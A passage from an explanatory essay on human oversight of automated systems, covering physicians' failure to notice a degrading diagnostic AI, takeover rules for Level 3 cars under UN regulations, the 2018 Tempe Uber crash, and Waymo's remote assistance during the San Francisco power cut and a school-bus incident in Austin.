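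In a November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* (summarised in Neely, *A human in the loop is not a control*, 2026), researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

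The physicians' involvement lowered accuracy while the AI worked and raised it a great deal once the AI had failed. At the start, the AI was 90% reliable, so accepting all its answers would have given an accuracy of about 90%, and the physicians scored lower than that. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so a physician who followed it every time would have scored 0%. The physicians must have rejected its answer in more than half the cases, although most of them never reported a general problem. Whether their review was worthwhile depends on how often such failures occur, and we can't learn that from this experiment.

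Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is often proposed to reduce automation bias. It did not improve performance. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The reason is uncertain. Perhaps making a first judgement protects doctors only when they have good grounds for it. Heart sounds are hard to interpret, and a doctor who is half guessing has little reason to disagree with a system that was nearly always right earlier in the session. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 357 patients in which primary care providers detected 46.2% of cases of significant heart valve disease with ordinary stethoscopes and 92.3% with a stethoscope that used AI. Weak first judgements would explain why the technique did not help, but not why the score was lower. Chance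 may explain some of the 13-point gap, since the experiment included only 48 physicians.

The stethoscope study, by contrast, shows how much a working AI can add, but it did not test whether the providers would notice a broken one. The two results are compatible, which is worrying, because AI helps most on tasks that doctors find difficult, where they are also least able to check it.

The heart-sound experiment has several limits. It was a laboratory task that tested one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. The mismatch might have alerted the physicians, but it may also have made the task harder and so exaggerated the effect of trusting the AI. The researchers call the results initial evidence.

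AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Explanations can only help clinicians who can recognise when an explanation is bad.

Neely proposes mixing known errors into the work and measuring how often reviewers catch them. Lång and colleagues cite breast screening studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A hospital could place some of those old mammograms among the scans that the AI scores as low risk, and count how many the single reader finds. This would measure how often the doctor misses cancers that the AI also missed.

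## Cars that ask the driver to take over

A car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second, so a driver who was reading when the car asked them to take over must work out what is happening while the scene keeps changing. Regulators have responded with an unusually exact rule that specifies how many seconds the car must keep driving after it asks for help, and what it must do if the driver does not respond.

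### Levels 2 and 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the car's mistakes. UN Regulation No. 171 classes driver control assistance systems as Level 2 because they perform only part of the driving. A Level 3 car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away. When those conditions end, the car asks the driver to take over.

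SAE calls the person in a Level 3 car the "fallback-ready user". According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, this person must be able to drive and receptive to the car's requests. In an example from FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a car driving itself through a traffic jam reaches emergency workers who are directing traffic off the motorway at an exit after a crash. The car requests help, and the person in the driver's seat steers it off the motorway. The user also has to respond to obvious failures, such as a burst tyre, without a request.

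At Level 2, the driver must notice the software's mistakes without help, like the driller on an automated rig. At Level 3, the car must detect its own limits, which was difficult for the power-grid agents. Level 4 cars don't rely on the person inside, and some have no driver.

### What triggers a request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the detailed rules for Level 3. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which drive on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, applied only up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The January 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

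The regulation's term for a request to take over is a "transition demand". The car must make one in these situations, among others.

| Situation | When the request must start |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance | On detection |
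| A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| The driver leaves the seat | Once the seat has been empty for more than one second |
| The driver unbuckles the seat belt | At once |
| The driver seems unavailable | After a separate warning has run for 15 seconds at most |
| The driver presses a pedal or uses the indicator | Once the input is too strong to be accidental |

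These triggers are events or faults that a technical inspector can stage on a track, not confidence scores, and the manufacturer has to declare in advance which types of situation lead to a request. The car still has to detect the event, so one that mistakes roadworks for open road will not request a takeover.

The car must detect at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds to treat the driver as available. Otherwise, it must warn the driver immediately. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, warn for another 15, and then wait at least 10 after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, it would travel about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The car is still driving itself during this time, so the delay is dangerous only if something else goes wrong.

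### From the first warning to a standstill

The request to take over starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. If the driver was watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds and, while the car is moving, include something the driver can feel, such as a tug of the seat belt or a pulse of the brakes. The car keeps driving throughout. It is allowed to slow down but normally not to stop.

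If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre ("minimum risk manoeuvre" in the regulation) to bring itself to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², about half as hard as it could in an emergency. It stops in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or else in its lane. The system then switches itself off, and the driver must restart the car before using the system again.

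A car at speed *v* covers 10*v* in ten seconds, and braking steadily at *a* it needs a further *v*²/2*a* to stop.

| | At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the warning must escalate (4 s) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance from request to standstill | about 200 m | about 520 m |
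| Total time | 14 s | 19 s |

These figures are for a car that holds its speed until it starts to brake. At 130 km/h, the takeover request would have to come at least half a kilometre before the exit where the car's automation ends.

A car travelling at 130 km/h will reach fallen cargo 200 metres ahead in 5.5 seconds, well before the ten seconds allowed for the driver to take over are up. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for avoiding the collision. While active, the system has to manage all situations, including failures, and must make an emergency manoeuvre if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. It can then brake as hard as the car allows. The driver may intervene at any moment, but the system should not depend on this to avoid a crash.

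This arrangement resembles the safe mode on a drilling rig, but the wait is longer and better defined. It also avoids the worst feature of the hand-over on Air France 447, where the autopilot disconnected without first giving the pilots time to take over. Its weakness is that the car may stop somewhere dangerous. If the driver is asleep, stopping in a live motorway lane at night with the lights flashing keeps the car from making its own situation worse, but a lorry behind it may not stop in time.

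### How fast drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, mostly in simulators. On average, drivers took over about 2.7 seconds after the request or the event that called for action, though the averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when doing something that occupied their eyes, especially with a device in their hands. They were faster when they heard or felt the request than when they could only see it, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment.

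The result about hand-held devices shows a gap in the regulation, which suspends entertainment on the car's own screens but does not affect phones or paperbacks. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before taking the wheel.

Urgency also made drivers faster, so the pooled average is a poor guide to how long a driver needs when the situation isn't urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take back control in a simulator with no emergency. They typically took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took over 25. Most would have met the ten-second limit comfortably, but the car would have begun to brake before the slowest took over.

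Take-over speed is a poor measure of success. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds to deal with an obstacle. The drivers given 5 seconds decided sooner but generally handled the car worse. In the expected-loss rule, a late request raises *q*, the driver's chance of error, even as it shortens the take-over time that many researchers report.

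### Hands back, understanding later

A driver can put a hand on the wheel in a second or two but needs longer to work out where the other cars are. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long this takes in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and judge their speeds. Placement improved with longer clips until somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20. The participants were watching a screen with nothing else to do, so a driver looking up from a book could well need more time.

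Drivers also need time to regain control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator, either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away for a while. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Under the regulation, the car waits ten seconds for a driver who does not respond, but a driver who responds can end the wait at once by gripping the wheel and steering or braking. An average driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds gives up more than 7 seconds in which the car would have kept driving, and takes control before most of Lu and colleagues' participants could have placed the traffic correctly. The regulation partly guards against this. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that he is attentive before it gives up control. The car may also resist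 an input that would cause an imminent collision, and may fade out its steering corrections. But the driver can pass the attention check by looking mainly at the road ahead or in the rear-view mirrors.

Drivers can fail to take over even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to intervene, and reminders kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers included in the main result (28%) drove into the object while looking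 at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the obstacle but assuming, after half an hour of faultless driving, that the car would deal with it. The result applies most directly to Level 2, since the car made no request to take over. With a Level 3 alarm, drivers would at least have known that the car was no longer coping. Some participants may also have trusted that a carmaker would not let them crash on its own track. Even so, the experiment undermines any test of readiness that relies on where a driver is looking.

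### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own experimental driving system. The system did all the driving, but one operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary, which is the role of a Level 2 driver.

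In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed how the car's software classified the pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
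| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it |
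| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car struck her at about 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's system failed to predict Herzberg's path mainly because it kept changing her label. Software needs an object's recent positions to predict where it will go. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a track, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

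Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised too many false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded during it. The system also would not brake at full force if doing so could no longer prevent the collision. By a rough estimate that ignores the time brakes need to build pressure, braking at 7 m/s² starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 30 km/h. Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's computer was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 16 km/h in the other three.

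The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The Safety Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

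The operator should have been watching, but the software also showed a strong sign of uncertainty. For about four seconds it kept changing its label for what was ahead, and its designers had not programmed it to respond to those changes. Asking the operator to take over at the first change of label would have given her five seconds, which Gold and colleagues' results suggest is tight. It would have been better for the car to slow down, as the drilling software does when it is uncertain about the well. Braking at 5 m/s² from 71 km/h takes about 39 metres, and the car was still about 50 metres away when it had 2.5 seconds left.

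### Whether a hand-over can be made safe

Some developers concluded early on that a disengaged driver can't be relied on to take over, even with better alarms. Google tested a motorway driving system on its employees in 2013, and cameras in the cars filmed them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping at up to 90 km/h. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of the project, told Reuters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of the context. Google dropped the feature and set out to build cars that need no driver.

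The regulation's supporters can accept most of that. They need the driver to be available, but the driver can be slow to respond because they don't rely on the driver in emergencies. The Scottish Law Commission, in a joint report with its counterpart for England and Wales, accepted that a person in a self-driving car does not need to monitor the road. Its requirements for a transition demand included a clear signal to several senses and enough time to gain situation awareness. If the car manages every sudden hazard and can stop somewhere reasonable, a driver who misses the request will cause a traffic jam and may be fined.

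The two sides disagree mainly about whether the car can cope with everything that happens faster than a person can respond, including its own failures. It plausibly can in slow traffic on a divided motorway, where other vehicles are moving at similar speeds, stopping takes 35 metres, and a car halted in a jam is not unusual. At 130 km/h the car must detect hazards further ahead and brake for longer, and it may have to cross lanes to reach the hard shoulder. The evidence against short-notice hand-overs is strong, and no warning period helps if the car fails to detect the problem.

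The regulation does not fully address the driver who responds too quickly. If he grabs the wheel after two seconds without knowing what is beside him, he replaces a system that could have kept driving, whereas if he had ignored the request, the car would have stayed in control and stopped. A longer warning helps only if he uses the time. The car could instead keep driving while he looks around, and release control only after some evidence that he understands the reason for the request. But there is no accepted measure of that understanding, and preventing the driver from taking over would create its own dangers, so the regulation's compromise is defensible. Still, the studies suggest that many drivers will not use the full ten seconds available to them.

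### Regulation No. 185

The UN's newer regulation, No. 185, covers all systems that do all the driving, at Level 3 and above. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle standards, voted for it on 24 June 2026. It was still legally a draft in early December, although many reports had described it as adopted. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, states that the regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months. The agreement has 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That seems unlikely, because more than half the parties took part in the June vote and all of those backed the rules. A UN official told AFP that he expected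 the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

A parallel text covers countries outside that agreement, including the United States and China, but does not bind them automatically. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can report that it is unable to do so.

The new regulation separates features that need a fallback user from those that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a car with the first kind must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe condition if nobody responds. Under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, even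 if a driver is present.

The draft rules change how cars are approved more than they change the hand-over itself. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe rules that rely less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a "safety case", which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough. The car must meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

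This could make hand-overs safer or less safe. A manufacturer could no longer cite a ten-second rule as proof that its warning is long enough, and a good assessor would ask for tests with distracted drivers, including what they did in the minute after taking over. A weak assessor might accept an average take-over time of 2.7 seconds and approve a short warning. Incident reports from cars on the road should eventually show which has happened, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

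### Few cars left to test it

The United Nations treaty register listed 57 parties to Regulation No. 157, but in late 2026 the regulation applied to few cars. BMW sold its Level 3 option, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 until the middle of 2026 and has left it out of the updated 7 Series. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that it worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h, and cost the equivalent of about 146,000 Czech crowns (around €6,000). Too few customers wanted it. Mercedes now sells its newest S-Class in the United States without its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which was limited there to about 40 mph (64 km/h). Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes plans to skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. Both companies attribute these decisions to what customers wanted, and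 neither cites crashes or failed hand-overs.

Part of Drive Pilot's price covered the equipment needed to stop the car without a driver. The system has backup steering, brakes and power, so a single fault does not leave the car out of control while it waits for the driver to take over. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said not every customer would pay for the extra sensors and safety equipment. A Level 2 car can leave them out because the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

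Carmakers are focusing on Level 2 systems that do more of the driving at much higher speeds. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let such cars overtake without the driver's confirmation and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European road safety campaign group ETSC, criticises the technology as risky. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test drive of one such system in California in November 2026. The system allows hands-free driving at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) while a camera tracks the driver's eyes. During the test, the car failed to detect another vehicle approaching fast from behind in the left lane and began to move into its path, and the reviewer had to grab the wheel.

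The reviewer was looking for faults and caught this one. An owner who has driven for months without trouble is more like the drivers in the Volvo experiment, and an eye-tracking camera would not have flagged the 21 who crashed. A Level 3 car in a traffic jam requires less of its driver, because it asks the driver to take over, allows at least ten seconds for a response and can stop by itself.

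## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for help

A Level 3 car can hand over to the person in the driver's seat. A driverless taxi may have only a passenger in the back, or nobody, so when it needs a person's judgement it has to contact someone elsewhere. Waymo employs staff for this in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They help one car after another, usually for a few seconds each. This keeps costs low, but the staff may not keep up when many cars need help at the same time.

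### Advice the car may refuse

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives a typical example. A car reaches roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern and asks a human agent which lane they are meant to close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars contact a remote agent when more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if the car could confidently continue alone. Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

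Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring at which the operator in Tempe failed. But they also start each case knowing nothing about it.

| What the person does | Kind of intervention | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question, such as which lane is closed | Partial | Routinely |
| Asks the car to use a certain lane, or proposes a path | Partial | In more complex scenes |
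| Makes a stopped car creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h) | Direct, over a short distance | Only in training, as of February 2026 |
| Gets in and drives the car away | Direct | When the car cannot continue by itself |

During a partial intervention, the car still steers and brakes, and it can reject or delay what the agent suggests. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross, then went ahead once the road was clear. The car also keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent, and Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

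Waymo says it has never used remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Such delays hardly matter for a question about cones, since the agent needs much longer than that to look at the scene and reply.

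When a Waymo car is truly stuck, somebody usually has to go to it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a car that was in the way after a shooting in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove it away.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It told Markey that agents answered requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. It would not disclose how often its cars request help, and Markey's office got no figure from the other six companies either. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds a week, and Waymo's cars made 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents could spend at most 106 seconds on the average trip, and presumably spend much less. That limit rules out a hidden workforce driving the cars, but it would allow an agent to answer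 a question or two on every trip.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, but in some cases a car would first ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that the check had worked in smaller outages. The check makes sense for one car, because a person can see within seconds whether the junction is clear, and a few seconds' wait does little harm.

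Waymo gave a fuller account in a January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. The cars kept waiting because Waymo had built them to stay at a dark light until an agent dealt with the request. In these cases the agent's response worked as an approval, although Waymo calls it "advice" in its letter to Markey. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or recalling them to their depots.

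Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, up to about 60 cases, people had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, so most crossings cannot have involved a long wait.

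*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that the delays still did harm. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Seven reports described cars in the way of public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Because the hotline was the route to direct intervention, it became overloaded just when partial intervention had stopped working.

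The backlog may not explain every blockage. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was in their way at the substation. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which cars need to reach an agent. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

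### How the queue forms

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the agents can answer *μ* = 40 requests a minute. On a normal evening 25 arrive, and nobody waits long. During a power cut *λ* = 50 arrive, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. A car that sends its request *t* minutes into the surge then waits

*W* = (*λ*/*μ* − 1) × *t* = 0.25*t* minutes.

After 8 minutes, the wait reaches two minutes, which is when California counts a car as stopped. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the queue takes another half hour to clear. Such a backlog is one reason suspending the service did not free the streets at once. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

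A real queue grows less regularly. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it also obstructs other cars, which may then need help.

In the expected-loss rule, the loss *c* from Waymo's check was normally a few seconds of waiting. On the evening of the power cut, *c* included several minutes stopped in the middle of a junction with an ambulance behind. No car could calculate *c* from its own cameras, because it depended on how many other cars were requesting checks. In the power-grid competition, each alarm an agent raised used up some of its own attention budget, but a taxi would have to allow for requests from the whole fleet.

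Where the cars waited made this worse. A car stopped at a junction is fairly safe for its passenger, but not for the traffic around it. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that if nobody answers, its safety requirements have the lorry carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but on 20 December many of them had a connection and were waiting their turn for remote help.

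By the end of January 2026 Waymo had added an internal alert that warns staff of a sudden increase in requests about dark traffic lights. It had also added a way to mark a district as having a power cut, which gives the cars there the context to cross junctions with fewer requests. In the illustration, if the marking eliminated two in five requests, 30 would arrive each minute and no queue would build up. To prevent a queue by hiring instead, Waymo would need at least a quarter more agents, most of whom would be idle on a normal evening.

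Marking a district lets a person make one decision for hundreds of cars, which is probably the right response to a problem they all share, but a mistaken marking would affect all of them. It also only solves the problem of dark traffic lights. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 several Waymo cars got stuck in heavy holiday traffic in San Francisco until their batteries died and they had to be towed. The city wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies.

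### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also answer promptly but wrongly. The US National Transportation Safety Board documented such a case in a preliminary record, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

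The car had done the right thing before it asked. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more plausible for some kinds of advice than others. A car can reject a suggested path that crosses a cyclist's path because it detects the cyclist independently. But if it asks about the bus's signals because it is unsure of them, it has much less to check the answer against.

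It could still give the answer less weight. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.045,

or about one in 22. That is far too high for driving past children, when the alternative is to wait a little longer. A second agent who independently said "No" would bring it down to about one in 1,000, although two people looking at the same poor picture are not fully independent. For a question like this, Waymo could reasonably let one agent's answer keep a car stationary but require two to set it moving.

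The case is also relevant to what the agent should be called. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help, which would make the agent something like a driver. Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that the car does all the driving and decides whether to use the advice. In Austin, the software did steer the car past the bus, but after a person had wrongly told it that the signals were off.

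Errors by remote staff are not the main explanation for Waymo's trouble with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars because their software sometimes let them set off too early after stopping for a school bus. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, says that most of the known violations happened after the company installed its fix. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a new inquiry in November 2026. The Safety Board has not yet determined the probable cause of the January case or reported how many of the others involved an agent.

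### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives two of the reasons. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

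Waymo had already paused freeway rides in the spring after similar incidents. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July with new software. Its cars then entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of those entries took place on 9 November, three days after Waymo had tried to prevent them by restricting where its cars could go. The company reported no collisions or injuries.

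Remote help probably could not have done much here. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the earlier recall, Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that does not recognise a closure would not request help with it. If the autumn incidents had the same causes, more agents or faster answers would not have prevented them.

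Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that speed is a further obstacle. A car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer, and may reach road workers before the remote agent has understood the question. The car can usually stop and wait in a city, but a minimal risk manoeuvre on a freeway has its own dangers.

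The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Until then, the company may test on California's freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but its service on city streets continues. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over two problems. One recall concerns hand signals from police at junctions, for which Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no remedy at the end of November.

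### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's strongest reply to its critics is its crash record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports this figure alongside the ban.

The company made the comparison itself, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. If driverless taxis with remote help cause far fewer injuries than ordinary driving, there is little case for having people routinely drive them remotely. The injury total could also hardly be this low if remote staff's mistakes often led to injuries.

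The figure cannot show whether remote help makes the cars safer. It reflects the combined effect of the software, the agents, the roadside crews and Waymo's choice of roads, and there is no fleet without agents to compare it with. It also counts only crashes with injuries, so it leaves out the delayed ambulance, the school bus in Austin and the closed lanes on Route 101, none of which involved a collision. The freeway incidents of October and November came after the period ended, and most of the miles come from slower streets because Waymo only began public freeway rides in late 2025.

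To judge the remote staff, an outsider would need to know how often cars ask each kind of question, how often the answers are wrong, and what the cars then do. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's guidelines, but this does not show how often the answers are wrong. Waymo told Markey that it measures the correctness and speed of its agents' answers and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake, so it must have much of this information. It declined to tell him how often cars ask for help, or to list the crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part, saying that these are trade secrets.

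## Software agents that ask permission

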